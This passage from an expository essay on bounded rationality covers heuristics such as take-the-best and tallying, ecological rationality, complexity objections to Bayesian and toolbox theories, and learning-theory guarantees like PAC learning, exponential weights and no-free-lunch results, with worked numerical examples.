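Tversky and Kahneman had already found that counts help, but they explained it differently. They asked people what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had a heart attack. The second figure cannot be higher than the first, but 65% of people gave a higher figure for the second. When the question asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25% made this mistake. But the error rate also fell to 31% when the question kept percentages and asked people to estimate the share of men over 55 before the share in the combined group. Much of the benefit of counts therefore seems to come from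 making it easier to see that one group lies inside another.

Natural frequencies also have part of the calculation built in, since the 12 and the 17 in the cab problem already reflect how many cabs there are of each colour. In a second study, with 15 students, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage tried frequencies expressed as percentages, which leave that calculation to the reader. About 11% of the answers were Bayesian, compared with 12% for ordinary probabilities. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage had predicted this result, but a mind with no special ability to handle counts would also produce it. Navarrete and Mandel (2016) write in *Improving Bayesian Reasoning* that most researchers now accept that natural frequencies help but still disagree about why.

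People can also misjudge counts. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group how many seven-letter words ending in *-ing* they would expect in four pages of a novel, and the median answer was 13.4. Another group estimated the number of seven-letter words with *n* as the sixth letter, and the median was 4.7, although every seven-letter word ending in *-ing* has *n* as its sixth letter. Gigerenzer accepts that judgments of frequency can go wrong, but he thinks psychologists should work out when they do instead of counting errors.

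More than half of the students' answers were still wrong with natural frequencies, so the original experiments did find a real weakness. They don't show how reliable people's heuristics are in general, because that depends on which problems people face. A rule that gives the right answer in 80% of cases would fail every question on a quiz made up of the other 20%. *Bounding rationality to the world* (Todd and Gigerenzer, 2003) describes a case where the choice of questions mattered in this way. People often seem overconfident when they answer general-knowledge questions and state how sure they are. Gigerenzer and two colleagues found that the overconfidence disappeared when they drew the questions at random from an environment instead of selecting them, and a later review of more than a hundred studies supported this.

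### Reliability without a model

If a rule's success depends on the problems it is used on, it makes little sense to ask whether the rule is reliable without naming an environment. Gigerenzer and Todd, in *Fast and Frugal Heuristics*, use the term *ecological rationality* for a good fit between a heuristic and its environment. They judge a heuristic by how accurate and fast it is in that environment, and by how little information it needs. They care much less whether its user's beliefs obey the axioms of probability.

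In an example from Simon, an animal lives where small heaps of food are scattered at random. It can feed itself by running around at random until it sees one, so it needs to see and move but doesn't need memory. An animal whose food is hidden in patches, with signs that show where the patches are, does better if it can learn what the signs mean. The first animal's method works without any beliefs about how food is distributed, as long as the food is in fact scattered at random.

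Norway rats use a simple rule to choose food. They prefer foods they have smelled on other rats' breath to foods that are new to them. This works because food that another rat has eaten is more likely to be good than something picked at random. A rat following the rule benefits from many other rats' experience without having any record of it. But a slow poison could defeat the rule, since a rat that had eaten it could still come home smelling of it, and the rule would not alert the others.

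The windshield rule that the crew of Flight 1549 used works the same way. Each rule relies on a regularity in the world instead of the calculations a modeller would have to do, and it is reliable for as long as that regularity lasts.

### Take-the-best and tallying

Gigerenzer complained that representativeness was too vague to test. Psychologists used it to explain why people ignore base rates, but when people gave base rates too much weight, psychologists could use another heuristic, anchoring, to explain that. He and his colleagues therefore write their own heuristics as step-by-step procedures that a computer could run. Each procedure specifies how to search for information, when to stop, and how to decide.

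Two of them apply to choices between two options, such as predicting which team will win a match. Both use cues, which are features that help predict the answer. A cue's *validity* is how often it has pointed to the right option, out of the past cases in which it pointed to either one.

**Take-the-best** works as follows:

1. Look at the cue with the highest validity.
2. If the two options are the same on that cue, move to the cue with the next highest validity.
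3. As soon as a cue separates the options, stop, and choose the one it favours.
4. If no cue separates them, guess.

**Tallying** ignores how good each cue is:

1. Look at the cues in any order, up to a number fixed in advance (here, all of them).
2. Count the cues in favour of each option.
3. Choose the option with the higher count, and guess if they are equal.

Suppose that Rovers are playing United in a cup match that cannot end in a draw, and that a fan knows four things about each team:

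| Cue | Validity | Rovers | United |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the top half of the league | 75% | Yes | Yes |
| Playing at home | 70% | Yes | No |
| Won its last match | 60% | No | Yes |
| No key player injured | 55% | No | Yes |

A fan using take-the-best starts with the league table. Both teams are in the top half, so the fan moves on to home advantage. That favours Rovers, so the fan picks them without looking at the last two cues. A fan who tallies all the cues counts two for Rovers and three for United, and picks United.

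Which of them is more likely to be right depends on how much each cue is really worth. Suppose the cues are worth 8, 4, 2 and 1 points, and the team with more points is more likely to win. Rovers have 8 + 4 = 12 points and United have 8 + 2 + 1 = 11, so take-the-best gives the better answer.

It would do so for any pair of teams in this league, because each cue is worth more than all the later ones combined (8 is more than 4 + 2 + 1, 4 is more than 2 + 1, and 2 is more than 1). The team that leads on the first cue where the two differ therefore always has the higher total. Cues like these are called *noncompensatory* because later cues cannot compensate for an earlier one. The fan gets the same answer as someone who adds up all the points, but needs to know only the order of the cues, not their values. Todd and Gigerenzer report a proof that no rule that adds up weighted cues can do better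 than take-the-best in such an environment.

If the cues are all worth 4 points, Rovers have 8 and United have 12. Tallying now gives the better answer, and it always will when the cues are worth the same, because the team with more cues then has more points. Tallying also does better in this match if the cues are worth 5, 4, 3 and 2 points, because United then lead by 10 points to 9 and take-the-best picks Rovers.

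Other rules depend on other structures in the environment. Someone hiring from a long line of applicants, who must accept or reject each one on the spot, can look at the first dozen without hiring any and then take the next one who is better than all of them. Todd and Gigerenzer report that this rule gives a more than 80% chance of hiring someone from the top tenth when there are between 100 and 1,000 applicants in random order. But if the best applicants tend to come early, as when other employers are hiring from the same pool, nobody better than the first dozen may turn up, and the employer will keep searching as the pool gets worse.

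### Why ignoring information can help

Gigerenzer and Todd claim that simple rules can be *more* accurate than fuller ones, not just match them with less effort. They imagine a man who records the weather every day for a year and uses the record to choose his clothes the next year. If last April 15 was hot, he wears shorts this April 15, and he often ends up cold and wet. He would do better with weekly averages, which discard most of what he wrote down. His daily record describes last year perfectly, but much of it is chance variation that won't recur. His mistake, which statisticians call *overfitting*, is to treat that variation as a pattern.

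The reason can be worked out exactly when the penalty for a wrong prediction is the square of the error. Let *Y* be the next observation. It equals a true average μ plus noise, which is zero on average and has variance σ². Someone uses past data to make a prediction $\hat f$. Different data would have led to a different prediction, so let $\bar f$ be the average prediction over all the samples that might have come up. The error then splits into three parts:

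$$Y - \hat f = (Y - \mu) + (\mu - \bar f) + (\bar f - \hat f)$$

Squaring this gives the three squared parts plus the products of each pair. On average, the products are zero. The noise in the next observation, *Y* − μ, averages zero whatever the past data were. The last part averages zero by the definition of $\bar f$, and the middle part is a fixed number. That leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-\hat f)^2\big] = \underbrace{(\bar f - \mu)^2}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - \bar f)^2\big]}_{\text{variance}} + \underbrace{\sigma^2}_{\text{noise}}$$

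*Bias* is how far a method's average prediction is from the truth. *Variance* is how much its predictions change with the sample used to fit it. No method can reduce the error due to noise, but a method with some bias can still predict more accurately than a less biased one if it has much less variance.

Suppose a train arrives 0.2 minutes late on average, with a variance of 1. One passenger always predicts that it will be on time. This rule has a squared bias of 0.2² = 0.04 and no variance, because the prediction doesn't depend on the data. Another passenger predicts the average delay over the last *n* trips, which has no bias and a variance of 1/*n*. The rule therefore has the lower expected squared error when 1/*n* is greater than 0.04, which means with fewer than 25 trips. After 10 trips, the expected squared errors, including the variance of 1 in the delays, are 1.04 for the rule and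 1.10 for the average. The errors are equal at 25 trips, and after 100 trips the average has the lower error, 1.01 compared with 1.04.

With little data, the on-time rule predicts better than the average because the second passenger trusts a small sample too much. The data are still useful. A third passenger could multiply the average delay by some fraction before using it as a prediction. After 10 trips, the best fraction is about 0.29, which reduces the error apart from noise to about 0.029, compared with 0.04 for the rule and 0.10 for the average. A Bayesian would do something similar by starting with a prior that favours short delays. The example is therefore consistent with the Bayesian principle that free information cannot be expected to hurt someone who uses it properly, though it also shows that ignoring information can be better than using it badly.

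Tallying resembles the on-time rule because it fixes the weight of every cue in advance, so its user needs to know only which way each cue points. A statistician who estimates the weights from a few past matches may get very different values from another set of matches. Take-the-best falls between these two methods, because its user doesn't need the weights but does need the order of the cues, which can also be wrong when it is estimated from a small sample.

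The formula doesn't carry over directly to picking winners, where a prediction is simply right or wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, bias and variance are no longer additive under that kind of scoring. Suppose that Rovers are the better team, and that a fan's estimate of their advantage varies between one goal and five depending on the data. The variance is large but harmless, because the fan picks Rovers every time. If bias had put the average estimate on United's side, variance would help by occasionally leading the fan to pick Rovers. Ignoring information can still improve accuracy in such cases, but the train example does not prove that it will. How often it does so has to be tested by comparing methods on real data.

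### Knowing which environment one is in

The ecological argument shows that a rule can be reliable in an environment its user cannot model, but not that the user can tell whether they are in such an environment. The passenger who always predicts an on-time train does best with fewer than 25 trips only because the true average delay is 0.2 minutes. If it were 0.5 minutes, predicting the average of past delays would become more accurate after four trips, and if it were 0.1 minutes, after 100. The passengers don't know the true average, and an estimate from 10 trips is typically off by about 0.3 minutes, which is more than the delay itself. With so few trips, they can't tell whether ignoring their data is safe.

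The football fan has the same problem. Take-the-best needs only a cue or two for each match, but someone first had to work out every cue's validity and rank the cues. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that counting only the steps after this ranking leaves out part of the computation the rule requires. The fan also has to know whether the cues are noncompensatory, because if they aren't, tallying might be the better choice.

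Todd and Gigerenzer say that how the mind chooses a heuristic is still an open question. They don't think it calculates which would be best, since that would require the heavy computation that heuristics are supposed to avoid. They suggest that each heuristic suits only certain tasks, which narrows the choice, and that people learn from experience which ones work where. Evolution has settled some of these choices, and culture passes on others. People also build environments that suit simple rules. For example, a driver can predict another car's turn from its signal because engineers and lawmakers made the signal informative.

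These explanations are most convincing where the environment is stable and mistakes soon become obvious. They work less well when a situation is new or has changed without anyone noticing. Todd and Gigerenzer argue that the most important cues tend to stay important when an environment changes. This is plausible for many cues, but it is another fact about the environment that a rule's user may be unable to check. If home advantage disappeared from the fan's league, a fan using take-the-best would keep picking the home side whenever the league table didn't separate the teams, until enough wrong predictions led the fan to rank the cues again.

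## The complexity objection that finding a fitting rule is intractable

A football fan can use take-the-best only after someone has ranked the cues, and a person who relies on many heuristics also has to know when to use each one. Complexity theorists argue that finding a set of rules that works well can take more computing than any person, or even evolution, could do. This objection is awkward for the ecological tradition, because Gigerenzer and his colleagues had used the same kind of argument against Bayesians.

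### Why Bayesian inference is hard

Complexity theorists study how the number of steps a method needs grows with the size of the problem. They usually count the steps for the hardest case of each size. Suppose a problem has 60 parts and a computer takes 1,000 steps per second. A method that needs *n*² steps for *n* parts finishes in under four seconds. A method that needs 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps takes about 37 million years. A computer a million times faster would cut this to 37 years, but adding 20 more parts to the problem would cancel the gain.

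Some problems have solutions that are quick to check but seem to be slow to find. One example is a puzzle with 60 switches and a list of conditions such as "switch 3 is on, or switch 17 is off, or switch 40 is on". Anyone can quickly check whether a given setting of the switches meets every condition. But nobody knows a method that always quickly finds such a setting or shows that none exists. This puzzle is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would give fast methods for a large family of other problems. Nobody has proved that fast methods for NP-hard problems are impossible, but most computer scientists believe they are, and both sides of this dispute assume so.

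Bayesian reasoners often use a *Bayesian network*, a compact way to represent probabilities for many connected facts. Each fact has a small table giving its probability for each combination of the facts that directly affect it. A doctor's network might link smoking to bronchitis and bronchitis to a cough. Inference means working out the probability of one fact given others, such as bronchitis in a smoker with a cough.

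In 1990 the computer scientist Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in these networks is NP-hard. The reason is that the switch puzzle can be written as a network in which a coin toss sets each switch, and a light comes on if the switches meet every condition. The probability that the light comes on is the number of settings that work, divided by 2<sup>60</sup>. Anyone who could quickly calculate this probability could also quickly tell whether the puzzle has a solution.

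Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximate inference is NP-hard too. If exactly one setting works, the probability that the light comes on is about 10<sup>−18</sup>, and if none works, it is zero. An estimate guaranteed to be within a factor of two of the truth would have to distinguish these cases. Simulating the coin tosses doesn't help to estimate how likely switch 3 is to be on given that the light is on, because the light would almost never come on in the simulation.

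Gigerenzer and two colleagues cited both results in 2008. They argued that a model of human thinking must be workable in the real world, where there are many cues, and that this rules out NP-hard models. Take-the-best easily meets this requirement, since comparing two teams on 60 cues in a known order requires looking up at most 120 facts.

But the results don't show that Bayesian inference is always slow. Cooper's result covers networks of every shape, but *A combination of exact algorithms for inference on Bayesian belief networks* notes that some kinds of network allow much faster methods. Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, point out that their result concerns networks that may contain probabilities arbitrarily close to zero. A reasoner also may not need to calculate probabilities. According to Princeton LIPS's *Complexity of Inference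 in Bayesian Networks*, some distributions are probably easy to sample from even though their probabilities are hard to calculate. Sampling would be enough for someone who imagines one possible outcome and acts on it.

### Why building a toolbox is hard as well

Otworowska, Blokpoel and colleagues (2018), in *Demons of Ecological Rationality*, used the complexity argument against the ecological tradition. They accepted that applying a heuristic takes little computation. But heuristics work well only when they fit the environment, and Gigerenzer and his colleagues credit evolution, development and learning with producing that fit. Otworowska's team argued that finding heuristics that fit is itself an intractable problem for these processes. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2019), in *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox*, extended the argument and answered objections to it. The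 cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij worked on both papers.

In their model, an environment consists of events, situations and actions. Each situation is a list of which events are present, and some actions are satisfactory in it. A heuristic is a list of cues to check in order, each paired with an action. The person takes the action paired with the first cue that applies, or a default action if none does. A toolbox is a set of heuristics plus a selector, which works the same way but picks a heuristic instead of an action. For example, the selector might check whether the question is about a tennis match. If it is, the person uses a heuristic for backing the famous player. Otherwise, the person uses one for trusting people who smile.

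Rich and colleagues score a toolbox by its *ecological rationality*:

$$er = \frac{\text{situations in which the toolbox picks a satisfactory action}}{\text{all situations}}$$

A toolbox is minimally rational if this score reaches a threshold, which can be any fixed number above zero, and if the toolbox stays within limits on the number and length of its heuristics. Gigerenzer and his colleagues never set a threshold, but Rich's team argue that they need one, because otherwise someone who never did anything satisfactory could count as rational.

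Otworowska and colleagues proved that finding a minimally rational toolbox for a given environment is NP-hard. They showed that a fast method for finding one could also be used to solve Dominating Set quickly, a problem already known to be NP-hard.

Suppose the station serves 100 villages, and the hills determine which villages can see smoke from which others. The dispatcher wants a rule for phoning at most ten villages and sending an engine if and only if at least one of them reports smoke. Following such a rule is easy, but to catch every fire, the dispatcher has to find ten villages such that every other village is visible from at least one of them. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten villages out of 100, and about 1.6 × 10<sup>27</sup> ways to choose 20 out of 200. A large number of options doesn't by itself make a problem hard, but nobody knows a method for this one that stays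 fast for every pattern of hills as the region and the number of calls grow.

The NP-hardness result holds for any threshold above zero, but low thresholds are hard to reach only in unusual environments. Suppose there are ten actions, and in every situation at least one of them is satisfactory. Then some single action is satisfactory in at least a tenth of the situations, and always taking it gives a score of at least 0.1. A threshold below 0.1 can be hard to reach only if the environment has more actions or includes situations in which no action is satisfactory.

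### Assumptions that do not make it easier

The general result covers environments in which no good toolbox exists, but Rich and colleagues proved that knowing one exists would not make the problem tractable. Suppose the dispatcher had a method that quickly found ten suitable villages whenever there were any. The dispatcher could run it on any map, stop it once its time was up, and check the answer. A solution would exist if and only if the method had named ten villages that worked. The method would therefore solve the original problem, which is NP-hard.

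Slow change doesn't make the problem tractable either. Suppose a species or a learner starts with a simple environment and a toolbox that suits it, then adjusts the toolbox each time a single event, action or situation changes. Any environment can be built up in such steps, so if every adjustment were quick, the whole series would quickly solve the original, intractable problem. A small change in the environment can require a complete overhaul of the toolbox, so a process that makes small improvements can get stuck with a poor one. For example, if trees grow up and block one line of sight, the only ten villages that work may be almost entirely different from the old ten.

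The problem also remains NP-hard with only two actions, with only one heuristic, or with heuristics so simple that each always recommends one fixed action. In the last case, all the difficulty is in the selector.

Rich and colleagues also consider the reply that humans got lucky. They compare this to seeing a coin land tails 100 times in a row and attributing it to luck with a fair coin, which is possible but less sensible than suspecting that the coin is biased. Humans would also have needed more luck each time their environment changed.

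Rich's team argues that successful heuristics such as the outfielder's don't answer the complexity objection, because researchers chose both the heuristic and the task, which makes it easy to find pairs that fit. The team concludes that the toolbox theory is incomplete, without calling it false, and that it lacks the advantage over Bayesian theories that its supporters claimed.

### Whether evolution could have done the work

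Lieder and Griffiths also rely partly on evolution to explain how people come to have good heuristics. So do defenders of *massive modularity*, the theory that the mind consists entirely of specialised mechanisms that each use little information. In *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020) argue that all three theories make thinking easy by leaving the hard part to evolution.

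They treat evolution as a search for a mind whose actions reach some average quality while using an acceptable amount of resources, and prove that this search is NP-hard for each theory. The proof applies even though evolution has no goal and relies on random mutation, because under standard assumptions random search is also subject to the limits on fast computation. Adding cultural evolution does not remove these limits.

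By contrast, Rich and colleagues prove that a mind like Simon's economic man's would be easy to evolve. Evolution would only have to produce a short program that lists every combination of actions and situations and picks the best action. But the resulting creature would take far too long to decide anything. The comparison shows that the work remains, whether evolution or the creature has to do it. It is not a serious suggestion about how humans evolved. Rich and colleagues think it likely that evolution did part of the work and left people able to put together their own strategies, in a world "friendly" enough to make this possible. They admit that this is not yet an explanation.

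### How hard the actual cases are

Cue ordering gives a way to check how much the worst cases matter in practice. A rule like take-the-best needs an order for its cues and a direction for each, meaning which option it favours. With *k* cues, there are

$$2^k \times k!$$

possible rules. Ten cues give 1,024 × 3,628,800, or about 3.7 billion. Schmitt and Martignon (2006), in *On the Complexity of Learning Lexicographic Strategies*, proved that finding the best order is NP-complete even when the directions are known, which means that it is NP-hard but that proposed answers are quick to check. They also proved that no fast method can guarantee to make at most twice as many mistakes as the best order, or any other fixed multiple, unless every NP-complete problem has a fast method.

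Take-the-best avoids this search by measuring each cue's validity once and ranking the cues. A *greedy* method does a little more work. It picks the cue with the highest validity, sets aside the comparisons that cue has decided, and measures the other cues again on what is left. An example from Schmitt and Martignon, in *On the Accuracy of Bounded Rationality*, shows why this can help. It has three cues and four past comparisons:

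| Comparison | Cue A | Cue B | Cue C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No difference | Right | Wrong |
| 2 | Right | Wrong | No difference |
| 3 | Right | Wrong | Right |
| 4 | No difference | Right | Right |
| Validity | 100% | 50% | 67% |

Take-the-best uses the order A, C, B and gets the first comparison wrong. The greedy method also starts with A, which decides comparisons 2 and 3. On the other two comparisons, B is right both times and C only once, so the method puts B next and gets all four comparisons right. Schmitt and Martignon proved that the greedy method always finds a perfect order if there is one. Otherwise, it makes at most *n* times as many mistakes as the best order, where *n* is the number of cues.

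Şimşek and Buckmann report in *Learning From Small Samples* how well different cue orders did on the well-known task of judging which of two German cities has more people. The task used nine cues, such as whether a city has a team in the national football league.

| Order of cues | Share of comparisons right |
|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.758 |
| Greedy | 0.756 |
| By validity | 0.742 |
| Random | 0.700 |

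The greedy method got only two more comparisons wrong per thousand than the best order did. The theorem's bound did not limit the error here, since nine times the best order's error rate of 24.2% is more than 100%. Şimşek and Buckmann also compared the methods on 63 data sets on subjects from biology to sport. The greedy order was the same as or very close to the best order in every data set, although they had to approximate the best order when there were seven or more cues.

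An NP-hardness proof shows that any fast method must fail on some inputs, but those inputs may be rare or may never come up, so the proof is weak evidence of how hard a typical case is. The order that best fits past data may not be worth finding anyway, since it would often overfit, as Şimşek and Buckmann expect.

But these data sets start with a short list of cues that somebody already thought were relevant. A person judging the size of a city has to choose cues from thousands of facts, and also has to recognise that the question suits take-the-best. Rich and colleagues were concerned with this whole task. The results on cue ordering suggest that putting the cues in order is usually easy, but they don't show that the rest of the task is.

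### Easier environments, rewards and copying

A problem that is NP-hard in general can be *fixed-parameter tractable*, meaning that it is easy when some feature of it stays small. Cue ordering is an example. Once a fan has used a set of cues, the comparisons still undecided depend on which cues are in the set, not on their order. The exact method that *Randomized Algorithms* describes for small problems can therefore work through sets of cues instead of trying every order. Twenty cues have about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> orders but only about a million sets. The work doubles with each extra cue but grows only in proportion to the number of past comparisons, so a computer can handle a very long record if there are few cues.

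Keeping a number small doesn't always help this much. The dispatcher who may phone only ten villages still has about 2.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> choices if there are 1,000 villages, and no known method avoids this growth for every pattern of hills. Sweers (2015), in *Adapting the Adaptive Toolbox*, looked for restrictions that would make a whole toolbox fast to build. She found some that work, all of them restrictions on the environment, and others that don't. Supporters of the ecological tradition could use this result to answer the objection, but they would have to show that real environments meet those restrictions and that learning or evolution takes advantage of them.

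People may also learn which heuristic to use from rewards. In a theory that the psychologists Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto proposed in 2006, each strategy a person knows has a score. The person picks a strategy with a probability equal to its share of the total score, then adds the payoff to that strategy's score. Suppose take-the-best and tallying both start at 10, and payoffs have since added 10 points to take-the-best and 2 to tallying. The person will now use take-the-best with probability 20/32, or about 63%. Sweers reports that Rieskamp and Otto's experiments suggested that people learn this way.

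This requires very little computing, because the person chooses among a few strategies for one kind of problem. It also leaves out much of the task that Rich and colleagues proved hard. The person must already know the strategies and recognise when a new problem is the same kind as earlier ones. A selector that responds to many details of each situation can be hard to find even when the heuristics are trivial. The theory also depends on feedback, which may come late or never for decisions such as choosing a career.

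Another reply is that most people don't need to search, because they can borrow rules from others. Şimşek and Buckmann mention social learning as one way to find out which option a cue favours. Checking how often a borrowed rule has succeeded is much easier than finding it. But somebody had to find the rule first. If each new event in the environment doubles the search, a million people sharing it can handle only about 20 more events than one person can, and eight billion people about 33 more. Copying therefore can't explain how people found good rules if the search was as hard as in the worst cases.

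### Deciding how to decide

Someone who tries to choose a heuristic carefully also faces an infinite regress. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, gives the example of deciding how much to save for retirement. Thinking takes time, so the person should also decide how to think about saving. There are many ways to make that decision too, so the person should decide how to choose among them, and so on.

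Some theorists try to solve the whole series at once by proving that it stabilizes after enough levels, often infinitely many. Thorstad objects that such proofs have little to do with the problems bounded people face. The philosopher Jon Elster proposed stopping at some level and satisficing. But a satisficer has to set an aspiration level and an order for examining the options. Thorstad points out that people can deliberate about these too, so the regress continues.

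Thorstad's own answer is to judge each level separately. An amount of savings is rational if no other amount has a higher expected value, and a way of thinking about savings is rational if no other way does better once the time and effort of thinking are counted. Neither judgment depends on whether the person chose well at the level above. He also thinks people probably face only the first few levels, because they can't deliberate about the rest.

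He illustrates the separation with a well-known puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Evidence suggests that they often sense a risk of error but give the quick answer anyway. Checking every quick answer would take too much effort, so the policy of usually trusting them may be rational even though this answer is not.

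Under Thorstad's proposal, the regress doesn't show that nobody can ever choose rationally, because a person can use a good heuristic without first having chosen it by a good method. But the proposal doesn't help anyone find a good heuristic. His standard at each level is the best available option, and finding that option may be NP-hard, as it is when someone looks for the best order for a fan's cues.

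A rule can be reliable even if its user never chose it, as with the Norway rats' rule for picking food. But a person who wants to *know* whether a rule is reliable needs some way of judging it, and will eventually have to rely on a method they haven't checked.

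## The learning-theory case for guarantees relative to the best available method

A fan choosing between take-the-best and tallying needs to know how much each cue is worth, and a Bayesian has to hope that the truth is on the list of hypotheses. Learning theorists avoid both requirements by guaranteeing only that the fan will do nearly as well as the best method on a list, not that the fan's beliefs are true. This guarantee holds even if every method rests on a false picture of football, because it only compares the fan's record with the methods' records.

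### Learning from a sample

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced *probably approximately correct* learning in 1984. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) explains it with papayas. Someone new to the fruit wants to predict from colour and softness whether a papaya will be tasty. They have a list *H* of possible rules, taste a random sample, and adopt a rule that predicts every papaya in the sample correctly.

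The rule could still be bad if the sample happened to miss the papayas it gets wrong. Suppose a rule is wrong about more than a share ε of all papayas. The probability that it gets *m* random papayas right is less than (1 − ε)<sup>*m*</sup>, which is itself less than *e*<sup>−ε*m*</sup>. With |*H*| rules on the list, the probability that any bad rule survives is therefore at most |*H*|*e*<sup>−ε*m*</sup>. To keep this below a chosen level δ, the learner needs a sample of

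$$m \ge \frac{\ln(|H|/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

With 1,000 rules, 231 papayas are enough to be 99% sure of finding a rule that is wrong at most 5% of the time. With a million rules, 369 are enough, because the required sample grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules.

The calculation assumes realizability, since some rule on the list has to be perfect. But two papayas of the same colour and softness may taste different, and then no rule based on those features can be. In 1992 David Haussler formalised *agnostic* learning, which drops the assumption. The learner picks the rule *h* with the fewest mistakes in the sample. Writing *L* for a rule's true error rate, the guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

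$$L(h) \le \min_{h' \in H} L(h') + \varepsilon$$

With a sample of 2 ln(2|*H*|/δ)/ε² papayas, every rule's error rate in the sample is probably within ε/2 of its true error rate. If so, the chosen rule may look better than it is by up to ε/2, and the best rule may look worse than it is by up to ε/2, so the chosen rule's true error rate is at most ε higher than the best rule's.

For the same 1,000 rules and the same levels of accuracy and confidence, the agnostic learner needs 9,765 papayas instead of 231. If the best rule on the list is wrong 30% of the time, the learner probably picks one that is wrong at most 35% of the time.

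Both versions assume that the sample and the future cases are independent draws from the same source. Neither version gives a guarantee to someone who learns about papayas on one island and then moves to another, or to a fan whose league loses its home advantage.

### Exponential weights

Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues (1995), in *How to Use Expert Advice*, dropped that assumption as well. They studied how to predict a sequence of 0s and 1s without assuming anything about its source, so an opponent who wants the learner to fail could be choosing it.

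The learner consults *N* forecasting methods, which the field calls experts, although an expert can be as simple as "always predict a home win". One of the main ways of combining them is the exponential-weights algorithm, which *Prediction, Learning, and Games* (Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2006) sets out:

1. Give every expert a weight of 1.
2. In each round, collect the experts' forecasts and forecast their weighted average.
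3. See what happens, and give each expert a loss between 0 and 1.
4. Multiply each expert's weight by *e*<sup>−η × loss</sup>, then go back to step 2.

The learning rate η determines how quickly an expert loses influence when it makes mistakes. Suppose a fan uses take-the-best and tallying as the two experts, with η = 0.5. Take-the-best has picked the wrong team 6 times and tallying 9 times, so their weights are *e*<sup>−3</sup> and *e*<sup>−4.5</sup>, and take-the-best has about 82% of the total weight. If take-the-best now picks Rovers and tallying picks United, the fan gives Rovers an 82% chance. If United win, take-the-best's share drops to 73%.

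The fan's regret is the fan's total loss minus the total loss of whichever expert turns out to have done best. After *T* rounds,

$$\text{regret} \;\le\; \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}$$

and setting η to $\sqrt{8 \ln N / T}$ gives the lowest limit:

$$\text{regret} \;\le\; \sqrt{\tfrac{T}{2}\ln N}$$

With 100 experts and 10,000 rounds, the regret is at most about 152, or 1.5% of the rounds. With a million rounds, it is at most about 0.15% of the rounds. A learner who doesn't know in advance how long the game will last can lower η as the game goes on, which roughly doubles the limit on regret.

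The proof keeps track of the experts' total weight, *W*, which starts at *N*. If the best expert's total loss is *L\**, its weight ends at *e*<sup>−η*L\**</sup>, so *W* can't end any lower than that. But whenever the learner does badly, the experts responsible lose weight, and *W* shrinks. More exactly, in a round where the learner's loss is ℓ, ln *W* falls by at least ηℓ − η²/8. If the learner's total loss is *L*, the fall over all *T* rounds is at least η*L* − η²*T*/8, and it is at most ln *N* + η*L\**. So

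$$\eta L - \frac{\eta^2 T}{8} \;\le\; \ln N + \eta L^*$$

and dividing by η gives the bound. The Bayesian convergence proof used the same idea, but here the best expert takes the place of the true hypothesis, and nobody has to assume that it is right.

The proof requires a scoring rule under which an averaged forecast never does worse than the average of the experts' scores, and it requires the learner to hedge. Suppose one expert always predicts a home win, the other always predicts an away win, and an opponent chooses the results. A learner who names a winner by a fixed rule can be wrong every time, even though one of the experts is right at least half the time. A fan who has to name a winner can pick at random, choosing Rovers with probability 82%. The bound then limits the expected number of mistakes, provided the results don't depend on the random draw.

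The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg points out in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction* that Bayes' rule is a special case of this algorithm. With the logarithmic score and η = 1, step 4 multiplies each expert's weight by the probability it gave to what happened, exactly as Bayes' rule does. The regret then never exceeds ln *N*, however long the game lasts. With two hypotheses that limit is about 0.69, which is why the watcher of the fair coin had such low regret despite considering only false hypotheses. So Bayes' rule has a justification that doesn't depend on realizability, though the guarantee is much weaker than convergence to the truth.

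*When Is Inductive Inference Possible?* (Lu, 2023) shows how much weaker the guarantee becomes when the truth may be missing from the learner's list. If the truth is on the list, a learner can be sure of making only finitely many mistakes exactly when the list can be divided into parts numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, each with a learner that never exceeds some fixed number of mistakes. Solomonoff's list of programs meets this condition. If the truth may be missing, the same lists allow a regret that grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, *T*, and no learner can avoid that growth unless the list is trivial. The regret per round still shrinks toward zero, but the total has no limit.

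### No free lunch

In the 1990s, David Wolpert published results that seem to rule out any such guarantee. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, illustrate them with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl can be hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. Someone has tasted six kinds and wants to predict whether the other two are tasty. Each of the two may be tasty or not, which gives four possibilities. For each possibility, the table shows how many of the two bowls three different predictions get right.

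| Truth about the two bowls | Predict neither tasty | Predict both tasty | Predict only the first tasty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither tasty | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Only the second tasty | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only the first tasty | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Both tasty | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| **Average** | **1** | **1** | **1** |

Every prediction gets one right on average, whatever the first six bowls were like. Wolpert proved much more general versions and concluded that, averaged over all possible worlds, all learning methods do equally well on cases they haven't seen. Statisticians often choose between methods by *cross-validation*, which means testing each one on data held back from it and keeping the one that does best, but averaged over all possible worlds, keeping the one that does worst would work equally well.

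Sterkenburg and Grünwald object to the average because it gives all four possibilities the same weight, which they say amounts to assuming that nobody can learn anything. Suppose someone gives the same probability to every possible sequence of 101 coin tosses. Two of those sequences begin with 100 heads, one ending in heads and the other in tails. So after seeing 100 heads in a row, this person still thinks heads and tails are equally likely on the next toss. It is unsurprising that no method does better than another under that assumption. Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that Wolpert gives no good reason to weight worlds equally, or to suppose that worlds have objective probabilities at all.

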